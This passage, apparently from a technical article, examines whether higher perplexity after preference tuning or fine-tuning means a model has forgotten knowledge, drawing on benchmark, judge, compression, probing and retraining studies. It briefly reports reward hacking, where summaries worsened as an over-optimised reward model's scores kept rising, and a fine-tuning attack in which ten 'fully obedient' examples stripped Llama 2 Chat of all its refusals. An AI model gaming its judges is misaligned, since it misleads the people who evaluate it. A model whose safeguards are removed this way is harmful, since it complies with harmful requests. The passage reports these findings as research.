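| ARC-Challenge (science) | 55.4% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 71.1% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 52.5% | 44.4% | 41.8% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.6% | 53.1% | 51.1% |
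| **Average** | **65.8%** | **59.5%** | **58.7%** |

The average fell by 7.1 points, of which continued pretraining caused 6.3 and preference tuning only 0.8. Someone who compared only the first and last columns might have blamed DPO for a loss that mostly happened before it began. Continued pretraining lowered the average even though it trained the model on next-token prediction, the task that perplexity measures.

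GSM8K accounted for about three fifths of the damage from continued pretraining. Its scoring required a particular answer format, so some of the loss could be due to formatting. But in a second experiment with more flexible scoring, continued pretraining lowered the GSM8K score just as much, from 77.3% to 51.8%.

The small loss in the preference stage doesn't prove that DPO is harmless. Half of the training data in that stage was general preference pairs, which Yamamoto and Kawahara included to prevent forgetting, but they did not measure how much these pairs helped. The order of training was also unusual. Continued pretraining came after the model had become an assistant, so some of what the model lost may have been assistant behavior.

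General benchmarks can also miss damage to the knowledge that matters most to a user. The runs that trained on all the preference data each lost about 1.5 points on the six-benchmark average, but their accuracy on questions about the articles ranged from 47.0% to 58.0%. The lowest accuracy came from ordinary DPO at a high learning rate. It was 9 points below the accuracy before preference tuning, although broken answer formats caused part of that drop.

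Mixing in some of the earlier training data can limit forgetting in other stages too. *EvoLM* found that training a base model on more mathematical text gradually lowered its scores on general benchmarks. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of such text solved 19.3% of school mathematics problems after SFT. When the researchers replaced 8 billion of those tokens with general web text, the model forgot less and solved 21.0%.

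### When the benchmark is at fault

Benchmark scores are also imperfect measures of capability. If test questions appear in the training data, a model can gain points by memorising answers, which may hide a real loss. In their second experiment, Yamamoto and Kawahara found that 3.5% of the test questions appeared word for word in the training data, and removing them changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Such checks catch only exact copies, but a model can also benefit from training on similar questions, as Yuan's extraction task may illustrate.

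Contamination can also exaggerate the loss of capability. If a base model memorised a benchmark during pretraining and tuning disrupts that memory, its score falls even if it can solve new problems as well as before. Perplexity has the same weakness when the held-out text appeared in the pretraining data.

Longer answers can also lower a model's benchmark scores without any loss of capability. In *EvoLM*, models trained on 350,000 or more reinforcement learning examples suddenly scored much worse. Their answers had often grown past the limit on how much text the model could handle, and an unfinished solution counts as wrong even if the model was on the right track.

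The scoring of multiple-choice questions has a closer connection to perplexity. Many evaluations never let the model write an answer. They calculate the log-probability of each option after the question, often averaged over its tokens, and count the option with the highest value as the model's choice. When the program averages over tokens, this is simply the option with the lowest perplexity. Ouyang and colleagues scored HellaSwag in this way. Take a question with two options and invented perplexities:

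| Model | Perplexity of the correct option | Perplexity of the wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4 | 6 | Correct |
| Tuned, both options affected equally | 8 | 12 | Correct |
| Tuned, correct option affected more | 10 | 9 | Wrong |

In the second row, perplexity has doubled but the score is unchanged. In the third, the model fails the question but might still write the correct answer in its own words if asked. Scores of this kind are not fully independent evidence about perplexity, because a change in how the model words its answers can affect both. Tests in which the model writes its own answer avoid this problem but are more prone to faults such as strict matching and length limits.

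Scoring by likelihood can also understate what a tuned model knows. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested Gemma4-E2B, a small chat model from Google, on MMLU without the chat template, comparing the likelihoods of the answer options. It scored 29.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Two separate software packages produced almost the same result, so a programming error is unlikely. After continued pretraining on short texts about changing facts, such as which club a footballer played for, the model scored 52.8%. Those texts could hardly have taught it the law, medicine and physics that MMLU covers. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the training had made the model behave like an ordinary text predictor again, as this scoring method requires.

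## Answers judged better despite worse likelihoods

Many requests to an assistant, such as those for advice, stories or summaries, have no single correct answer that a benchmark could check, so developers also have people or a language model judge how good the answers are. In several studies, judged quality rose as perplexity rose, whereas it should have fallen if higher perplexity meant damage.

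Most of these studies used SFT rather than preference tuning, and most measured perplexity on held-out answers to prompts. They test whether tuned models with better likelihoods also give better answers, but they are only indirect evidence about an assistant's perplexity on a newspaper article.

### Three early cases

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes through their example answers. Loss on held-out answers rose after the first pass, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but reward model scores and human ratings both improved with further passes. They therefore chose their final SFT model by reward score instead of loss. They don't report the size of the improvement.

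In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. As training went on, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, but so did the quality of the model's answers, which ChatGPT graded for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Instead of relying on perplexity, the team used 50 test prompts to choose a version by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data. Crowd workers later found the finished model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. But they rated only the finished model, so the evidence that quality rose along with perplexity comes from ChatGPT's grades and the team's own impressions.

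Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the same data. One used the settings of Alpaca, a popular early recipe for instruction tuning. For the other, the team tried 80 combinations of settings and let a judging model pick the best. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then compared the two versions' answers to 170 prompts:

| Measure | Alpaca's settings | Settings chosen by the judge | Ties |
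|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.75 | 2.81 | – |
| Wins according to people | 21 | 82 | 67 |
| Wins according to GPT-4 | 17 | 40 | 113 |
| Wins according to GPT-3.5 | 26 | 45 | 99 |
| Average on four benchmarks | 48.8% | 50.3% | – |

All the judges preferred the version with the higher perplexity, but the difference is only 2%, or about 0.02 nats per token, a twentieth of the rise in Seed-OSS. The team had also searched for settings that a judge would like, not for low perplexity. The comparison shows that a tiny difference in perplexity is a poor reason to prefer one model to another. Wang and colleagues go further and call perplexity unsuitable for instruction-tuned models, but a single pair of models is not enough evidence for that.

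These results are from 2022 and 2023, and the models are far weaker than current ones. None of the three studies reports how quality changed with perplexity in enough detail to show how strong the relation was.

### A tenfold rise on ordinary text

*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger rise in perplexity, measured on ordinary text. The researchers trained base models on 2,000 short extracts from stories for 20 passes, until the training loss was close to zero, which they call hyperfitting. The models then continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, stories and BBC news reports, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Freelance raters compared each continuation with the original text. The table shows how often they judged the model's version at least as good. The last column gives results for the original models when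 they sampled at random from the more probable tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on the openings, before → after | At least as good as the original text, before → after | Before, with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 245 → 467 | 4.9% → 34.3% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 34 → 545 | 17.1% → 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 → 389 | 25.6% → 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 → 255 | 34.4% → 52.4% | – |

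The models rarely copied their training data verbatim. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with it, and blocking such copying in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

Much of the improvement came from reducing the repetition that base models tend to produce under greedy decoding. In one example, the original Llama 3.1 8B kept repeating the same sentence about a cricketer's career. Random sampling also reduces such repetition, and the hyperfitted model was only 4.4 points ahead of the original with sampling. It had no lead on shorter continuations of 96 tokens.

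Hyperfitting raises perplexity because it makes the models put much more probability on their top choice for the next token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the top choice on the test texts rose from 48% to 74%. After the words "press coverage of Manchester", the hyperfitted model gave "United" a probability of 93%. It gave "City", the word in the actual text, only 2%, down from 21% in the original model. The loss on this word therefore rose from 1.6 to 3.9 nats, although "United" would also have been a good continuation.

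But sharper probabilities are only part of the explanation. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) hyperfitted TinyLlama and found that its top choice differed from the original model's in 43% of cases. The share of distinct tokens in its texts rose from 0.40 to 0.68. Lowering the original model's temperature until its predictions were equally sharp left that share at 0.40, as expected under greedy decoding, because temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. These results measure the variety of the texts rather than their judged quality.

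Hyperfitting shows that a model's perplexity on ordinary text can rise tenfold while people find its writing better. However, hyperfitting is not preference tuning, and it isn't a practical way to build an assistant.

### Loss still ranks models within one recipe

Loss still gives some information about answer quality. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a study by researchers at Baseten, tested the relation on four tasks from the company's customers. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in 224 runs, each a single pass through 5,000 examples. Some runs changed all the parameters, and others used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. Within each combination of model, task and method, only the learning rate and the number of examples per training step varied. GPT-5.5 graded the answers to 200 held-out prompts per task.

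Runs with lower validation loss tended to produce answers that were judged better. The rank correlation was between −0.38 and −0.88, depending on the model and the method, except in two of the sixteen combinations, where it was close to zero. Those two had only eight runs each, with very similar losses. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a learning rate.

Before any fine-tuning, the team tested nine models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. Lower loss again went with better grades within each family, but not always between them. On some tasks, the Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of the same size but got worse grades. The families also use different tokenizers, which makes their losses per token hard to compare.

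The runs within each recipe shared the same training data and objective. Preference tuning changes both, so the strong correlations within a recipe can't justify treating higher perplexity after preference tuning as a sign of lower quality.

### What happens after the second pass

The same study also trained models for one, two, four or eight passes through the data. To check for side effects, the team used IFEval, a test of general instruction following, alongside the grades on the trained task:

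| Measure | By the second pass | From the second to the eighth pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out answers | At or near its minimum | Rises in every run, by 40–120% on the harder tasks |
| Judged quality on the trained task | Well above the starting model on most tasks | Holds or rises |
| General instruction following | Already below the starting model | Falls further in about half the runs |

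This is compatible with both the older findings and the correlations within a recipe. In the single-pass runs, a model trained with a badly chosen learning rate learned the task less well, which hurt both its loss and its answers. With more passes, a model that has already learned the task probably assigns more probability to the particular wordings it has seen. That raises the loss on other wordings but needn't make its answers worse. InstructGPT's SFT models and LIMA were trained for 16 and 15 passes respectively, well into the stage where loss and judged quality diverge.

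Ouyang et al. and Zhou et al. saw quality improve as loss rose, whereas in the newer study quality mostly held steady. One possible reason is that Baseten's training answers were unusually uniform. A model had revised each answer until it passed the task's own evaluation, so there may have been little left to learn after two passes through the data.

The older studies did not report whether the extra passes harmed other abilities. In the newer study, they did. When the team fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a customer-support task, its IFEval score dropped from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight. This damage did not show in judged quality on the trained task. After the longest runs, models also did worse than the starting model on every task they had not been trained on.

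Rising loss was also a poor guide to this damage. Across the runs, most of the decline in instruction following had come by the second pass, when loss was lowest. Loss later rose in every run, but instruction following kept falling in only about half of them. In one test, two versions of Qwen3-8B had almost the same loss after eight passes, 0.13 and 0.14 nats, but the first scored 15% on IFEval and the second 39%. They differed in whether the learning rate stayed constant or declined during training.

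### Why likelihood and judgement part

Loss on an answer depends on the probability of one reference wording. A judge reads whatever the model writes. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is the single word "Canberra". The table gives invented probabilities for whole answers:

| Model | "Canberra" | "It's Canberra" | "Sydney" | Loss on the reference | Correct answers |
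|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 70% |
| After tuning | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 98% |

The tuned model is right far more often, but its loss has more than tripled because it tends to answer in a full sentence. Advice and stories have far more acceptable wordings, and the reference is only one of them.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why training for likelihood doesn't produce the best text. First, log loss doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Second, it rewards a model for matching every human example, including the bad ones. Third, a model is trained to continue text written by people but has to continue its own text when it writes, so an early slip can lead it into text unlike anything in its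 training. The looping models in the hyperfitting study are a good example of this last problem, since they had much better perplexity on human text than the hyperfitted models did.

The second reason is that lower loss can improve a model's answers only up to a limit. A model that predicted human answers perfectly would write answers indistinguishable from them, so judges would prefer its answers to human ones only half the time. Stiennon and colleagues used RLHF to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references about 70% of the time. A model has to move away from its references to write better ones, and this normally raises its loss on the references, in line with the trade-off between probability and quality in ideal RLHF.

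The team also tested whether likelihood predicts human preference. In pairs of summaries from the RLHF models, raters preferred the one to which a supervised model assigned higher probability at most half the time. A reward model trained on human comparisons matched the raters' choices 62% of the time. Likelihood may still help to tell fluent text from gibberish, but it did not help to choose between summaries that were all fairly good.

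### What judges reward besides substance

Better ratings don't show that a model has kept its knowledge. A judge sees only the text, and a long, well-organised and confident answer can look expert even if half of it is wrong. If tuning teaches a model to write such answers, its ratings could rise even as it forgets facts.

Length is the best-documented of these influences in the summarisation study. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the supervised ones, and length accounted for about a third of their advantage at 6.7 billion parameters. The reward model's scores favoured length more than people's judgments did. When raters improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

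A judge also becomes less reliable when a model is trained to score well with it. As Stiennon and colleagues trained harder against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, even as the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more. Human judges can also be unreliable. In an earlier project the team describes, contractors gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

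Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's verdict as a judge could depend on which answer came first, so they ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. This may be one reason the model judges in their table recorded more ties than people did. In Baseten's study, the judge applied the same criterion that the training answers had been revised to meet, so high grades partly reflect how the data were made.

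Agreement between people and a model judge gives limited reassurance. In the LIMA study, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, almost as often as the crowd workers agreed with each other (82%). But if people and GPT-4 both favor long answers, they will agree on them whether or not the answers are true.

### Good style with false facts

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and co-authors found that raters liked the answers of models trained to imitate a stronger one, but that these models gained little on factual tests. They had learned the stronger model's style but not its knowledge.

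Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* how learning a style can add errors. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, whose answers are long and detailed. The model learned to write long answers even when it lacked information about the subject, and some answers began correctly and then continued with invented facts. The team then had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and repeated the training. GPT-4 scored the new model's answers lower for depth but higher for accuracy and helpfulness. Four human experts who compared the two models also found that the one trained on shorter answers invented fewer facts.

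The experts traced 87% of 1,000 invented phrases to training examples about a similar idea. For instance, when asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model borrowed from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. With LoRA, the figure was 14%. LoRA mostly changed how sentences began, and the rest came from what the model had learned in pretraining. LoRA also gave better factual scores with 1,000 examples than full fine-tuning did with 326,000.

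Ghosh and colleagues did not measure perplexity or train models with RLHF or DPO. They report that the token probabilities of existing RLHF-tuned models have moved about as far from the base model's as those of LoRA-tuned models, which suggests that preference tuning may do less of this kind of harm. Their results still confirm that a model can learn an attractive style and lose accuracy in the same training run.

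Benchmarks and judges can disagree too. Wang and colleagues repeated their search for better settings with four other base models. For Cerebras-GPT, people preferred the new version by 88 wins to 25, but its average on the four benchmarks fell from 38.4% to 37.5%. For Bloom, people preferred it by 79 to 23, and the average fell from 41.7% to 41.4%. These drops are too small to prove damage, but they show that judges can strongly prefer a model that does no better on benchmarks. InstructGPT's scores on several benchmarks also fell during RLHF while its ratings improved.

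### How much of the gain survives these checks

Style and length don't explain all of the improvement. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, compared with 70% before the adjustment. Raters also scored accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, and the RLHF models scored higher than the supervised ones on all three. A summary counted as accurate if the post supported its statements, which raters could check by reading the post.

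On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' preferences.

Part of InstructGPT's lead came from format. Raters preferred its answers over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The better prompt evidently brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had, but InstructGPT's remaining lead was large.

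These replies make it hard to dismiss the ratings as a matter of taste, but they mostly concern how well a model uses the text it is given. Ordinary ratings rarely test whether it still remembers facts from pretraining. In the sample of customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. A model could therefore forget many facts before such ratings showed it.

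## Telling lost knowledge from unused knowledge

Benchmarks and ratings can show that a tuned model fails at something its base model could do, but not whether it still has the knowledge it needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting, in which training overwrites knowledge, from suppression, in which the model keeps the knowledge but rarely uses it. It reserves the term "alignment tax" for suppression. The guide tells the two apart by measuring perplexity on held-out pretraining text. By its rule, a spike means forgetting and a stable value means suppression.

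The guide gives no experiment to support this rule and no threshold for what counts as a spike. Perplexity can rise sharply even if the model has forgotten nothing, and a model can forget a great deal with little change in perplexity.

### When perplexity rises without forgetting

Llama 2 7B Chat, the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B and Seed-OSS 36B Instruct have perplexities 30–51% higher than their base models. Ideal RLHF can raise perplexity just as much without losing any information, and hyperfitting raised it about tenfold while people came to prefer the models' writing. So even if rises of 30–51% count as spikes, they don't show that the three models have suffered catastrophic forgetting.

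The guide also recommends adding a few examples to the prompt. If an ability then returns, the guide treats it as suppressed. This test can contradict the perplexity rule. In the artificial-grammar experiments of Luo, Lee and colleagues, loss rose on the dropped grammar rules, which would indicate forgetting under the perplexity rule. But the models could apply those grammar rules when they appeared earlier in the sequence, which would indicate suppression under the prompt test.

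A model can become more likely to produce a memorised answer while its perplexity on the surrounding text rises. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5-Math after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. On problems that had leaked into the model's training data, perplexity rose on the full text but fell on the answers alone. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose.

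### How averaging hides damage

Perplexity can also stay nearly level while a model loses facts, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on any particular kind of knowledge. If a share $f_g$ of the tokens belongs to group $g$, and tuning adds $\delta_g$ nats to the average loss in that group, perplexity is multiplied by

$$\exp\Big(\sum_g f_g\,\delta_g\Big)$$

Compare two invented changes to a model:

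| Change | Share of tokens affected | Added loss on those tokens | Added loss on average | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model forgets facts | 1% | 3 nats | 0.03 nats | 3% |
| The model's style changes | 100% | 0.1 nats | 0.1 nats | 10.5% |

Adding 3 nats to a token's loss makes the token 20 times less likely, so a fact the model gave a probability of 80% drops to 4%. Yet the harmless change of style raises perplexity more than three times as much as this drop does.

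Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, found a similar mismatch in real models. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in six ways, either by storing its parameters with fewer bits or by removing some of them (pruning). They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and tested the models on financial tasks. The last two columns give the change in the average score, in points:

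| Compression method | Perplexity | Classification | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | −0.7 | −5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| RTN | 7.96 | −3.7 | −5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | −13.6 | −18.3 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | −18.9 | −40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the methods correctly for classification but not for numerical questions. GPTQ raised perplexity by less than 4%, which a developer might call stable, but the model lost 5.5 points on numerical questions. AWQ raised perplexity more, yet the model lost only 1.7 points on them. The largest rises in perplexity came with the largest losses, so an extreme spike is a reasonable warning sign. But Wanda's perplexity of 18.17 doesn't show that the model lost twice as much on numerical questions as on classification.

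Unlike preference tuning, compression disturbs a model's parameters without training the model towards a new goal, so a rise in perplexity is more likely to reflect damage after compression than after RLHF or DPO. This should make damage easier to detect with perplexity, but much of the decline in performance on numerical questions still went undetected.

### Adding examples to the prompt

The easiest recovery test, as in the tungsten example, is to put a few worked examples before the question. It suits some of the losses that follow DPO. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO and two related methods lowered scores on common-sense questions. Some tuned models wrote out the content of an option instead of choosing one, and some replied that they didn't know. The paper attributes this to forgetting the task format and to a weaker understanding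 of questions. Worked examples could help separate these explanations, because they restore the format but should help little if the model no longer understands the question.

Examples in the prompt help base models too, so the base and tuned models must receive the same ones, as GPT-3 and InstructGPT did on DROP. The remaining gap between those two could reflect lost knowledge or knowledge that the examples did not bring out. Closing such a gap with examples is therefore much more informative than failing to close it. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha and co-authors (2024) in which a different prompt restored abilities that had seemed lost.

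### Retraining briefly

If prompts fail, a developer can retrain the model on a small amount of related material. The material must not include the tested facts, or the model could relearn them.

Zheng and colleagues designed such a test to study spurious forgetting. They pretrained a small model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, and then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

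To see what remained, the team trained copies of the model from various points for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then tested each copy on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the copy from the end of training. A model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, so it must have kept almost all the facts. It had lost the link between the questions and those facts.

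Zheng and colleagues also removed and then restored the safety behavior of Llama 2 7B Chat. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, the model went from refusing every harmful request in a test to refusing none. Training on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Ten examples could not teach a model 50,000 birthdays, but they may be enough to teach a general habit of refusing, so this recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training survived.

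The speed of recovery is further evidence of whether knowledge was lost or only unused. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that spurious forgetting often reverses after one to three passes through 50–100 examples, while real forgetting requires extensive retraining on the full data. These figures aren't fixed thresholds, because the speed also depends on the model, the task and the learning rate. A fairer test is to retrain the model on the missing facts and, separately, on new facts of the same kind. If it learns the old facts much faster, some trace of them remained. Psychologists have used the same idea since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much time he saved in relearning lists he could no longer recite.

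Ye and colleagues compressed their models again, this time using financial examples to guide the process. This repaired 53% of the errors that the first compression had introduced, but only 16% of the errors that the original model had also made. The repair drew on the original model's parameters, so it doesn't show that the compressed models had kept the knowledge. But the same comparison would strengthen a recovery test that uses retraining. If retraining mostly corrects answers to questions that the base model could answer, it is probably restoring old knowledge rather than teaching new material.

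Reinforcement learning can be a poor way to bring an ability back. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can overwrite abilities the model already had, including some it acquired earlier in the same training. This challenges the guide's view that the preference stage mainly suppresses knowledge. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model still produces, so once the model stops producing them, the ability doesn't return. Mixing the model's earlier successes into training reduces the problem. But a failure to recover during reinforcement learning doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge is gone, because worked examples or supervised training might still bring it out.

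### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal states with simple classifiers called linear probes. Palit and colleagues cite several studies in which probes solved old tasks that the networks' own outputs no longer solved. But a probe's accuracy can overstate the knowledge in a model, because with enough training examples the probe may learn part of the task itself. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model can use the information.

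Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared tuned models with their base models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* and found that post-training doesn't change where a model stores factual knowledge. It adapts the base model's internal representations and adds new ones. This is evidence against wholesale erasure, but a model's knowledge of a fact can degrade even if it is still stored in the same place.

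Palit and colleagues edited models to undo forgetting. When a model learns new facts, training first shifts its internal states in a direction that favors the new answers. The same shift occurs for old facts, so the model scores the new answers above the old ones, even though its internal states still differ from one old fact to another. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the average shift in the old facts' scores removed the collapse in recall, leaving only a slow decline caused by changes specific to each fact.

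The team then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model:

1. They selected facts that the model already answered correctly.
2. They trained it on new facts, either about invented people with random employers and home towns or about real products and their manufacturers. Recall of the old facts fell in both cases.
3. For each of the model's weight matrices, they calculated the change that training had made and removed its largest single component. In mathematical terms, this is the top singular component of the update.
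4. As a control, they removed a random component of the same size.

Removing the largest component restored recall of most of the old facts, while the control had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. However, it did more than reverse the training, because the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new facts.

Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered partly when the new facts were about invented people, but never when they were about real products. A developer who only continued the training would have concluded that the model trained on product facts had lost the old ones, although the edit brought most of them back. These experiments used next-token training and only one pretrained model, so they don't show how often preference tuning hides facts in this way.

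### Scoring only the answer

Measuring loss on the answer alone avoids the problem of averaging over a whole document. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, use separate losses for a document $d$ and for an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$L_d=-\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_t\ln P(d_t\mid d_{<t}),\qquad L_a=-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_t\ln P(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})$$

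Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until its perplexity on them fell to 1, which means that it predicted practically every token with certainty. It could answer only 27.6% of questions about the films, up from 9.5% before training. Instruction tuning raised this to 30.3%. With the relevant article in the prompt, the original model answered 72.2%.

A model can have low perplexity on a text and still fail to answer questions about it, which Jiang and colleagues call the "perplexity curse". For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* mentions that Jennifer Lame handled the editing. A model with a perplexity of 1 predicts her name almost perfectly after the preceding sentences, but may not produce it when someone asks who edited the film. A test of whether the model can use this fact must therefore measure the loss on her name after a question. When the team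 taught the model to answer questions before and during its training on the articles, accuracy rose above 45%, so the way a model learns a text affects whether it can use the facts in it.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, scored answers alone to measure forgetting. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on recent changes to Wikipedia, then tested it on TemporalWiki, a set of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object. They measured perplexity on the object's tokens only, and compared it with accuracy on separate multiple-choice questions about older Wikipedia articles:

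| Model | Average perplexity on TemporalWiki answers | Accuracy on older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 2,112 | 50.2% |
| After training on new text only | 6,209 | 43.0% |
| After training with scheduled review of old text | 2,785 | 51.6% |

Training on new text alone nearly tripled the perplexity of the answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. Scheduled review prevented most of the rise in perplexity and all of the accuracy loss. The two measures broadly agree, but the perplexities are hard to interpret. They are averages of perplexities rather than of losses, so a few very unlikely answers can dominate them. The starting perplexity was also above 2,000, which suggests that the model rarely gave these answers in this format even before the new training. The experiment also tested continued pretraining rather than preference tuning.

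Loss on the correct answer still depends on its wording, so it helps to also score wrong answers written in the same form, as Yuan did for company filings.

### Reporting more than one average

Developers could make a single perplexity figure more useful by reporting the change in loss for each kind of text and each kind of token, such as names, numbers, ordinary words and formatting, along with each group's share of the total. Refitting the temperature first would remove some of the effect of overconfidence.

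They could also report the KL divergence from the base model on the same text, averaged over positions:

$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}p_{\text{base}}(v\mid t_{<i})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid t_{<i})}{p_{\text{tuned}}(v\mid t_{<i})}$$

The inner sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so $D$ reflects all the model's predictions, not just the probability of the token that came next. It can't be negative at any position, so improvements on one passage can't cancel losses on another. But $D$ also counts changes that do no damage. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, object that KL penalises a harmless paraphrase as heavily as an error in meaning. Suppose a base model gives "film" a probability of 0.6 and "movie" 0.3. Swapping these probabilities produces a KL divergence of 0.21 nats. Making the same swap between "Canberra" and "Sydney", after a question about Australia's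 capital, also produces 0.21 nats.

Benchmark averages have the same weakness as average loss. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines forgetting as the drop in a single score that combines several benchmarks.

Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a worst-$k$ curve. For each benchmark $b$, they calculate the relative change in score, $\Delta_b=(s_b^{\text{tuned}}-s_b^{\text{base}})/s_b^{\text{base}}$. They then average the $k$ worst changes:

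$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}_k}\Delta_b$$

where $\mathcal{B}_k$ contains the $k$ benchmarks with the lowest $\Delta_b$. At $k=1$ this is the worst single result, and when $k$ covers every benchmark it is the ordinary average.

The team used the curve on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. They trained each model on one subject with reinforcement learning and tested it on ten benchmarks outside that subject. After training on medical questions, the smallest model answered 99.8% of them correctly, but its score for counting objects in pictures dropped by 67%. Averages over all ten benchmarks generally stayed flat because other scores improved. The damaged models still wrote fluent, well-structured reasoning, but it no longer matched the pictures. These figures are not typical of preference tuning, because text-only models forgot far less and the training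 rewarded correct answers rather than human preferences.

The worst of many benchmark results is also partly due to chance. If the measured change on each of ten benchmarks has a random error of 2 points, the worst change will average about −3 points even when training has changed nothing. Retesting the model on new questions from the worst benchmark corrects for this. An equivalence test, like the one Yuan used, can then show which of the other abilities the model has kept.

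A summary of test results cannot show damage to an ability that nobody tested. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that most studies of forgetting cover only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in practice. In Atreya and colleagues' study, mixing in randomly chosen old text limited the loss on older Wikipedia questions to four points, but the same model's score on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 6.8%. A test of Wikipedia knowledge alone would have missed that drop, though the result comes from a single training run.

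### Reading one model's results

Suppose that preference tuning raises a model's perplexity on held-out text from 8.0 to 9.6, or by 20%. By Roitman's rule, this looks like forgetting. The developer first breaks down the added loss, in nats:

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Added loss per token | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 90% | 0.19 | 0.171 |
| Names, dates and general facts | 9% | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
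| Drug doses | 1% | 0.70 | 0.007 |

Ordinary wording accounts for 94% of the rise. The developer then tests three abilities with 1,000 questions each. The retraining in the last column uses other questions of the same kind that don't reveal the test answers.

| Ability | Base model, with examples | Tuned model, no examples | Tuned model, with examples | Tuned model, after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
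| General facts | 70% | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Drug doses | 60% | 35% | 38% | 40% |
| School mathematics | 50% | 68% | 70% | 70% |

With examples in the prompt, the average score falls from 60% to 59.3%. The largest drop is 22 points, on drug doses.

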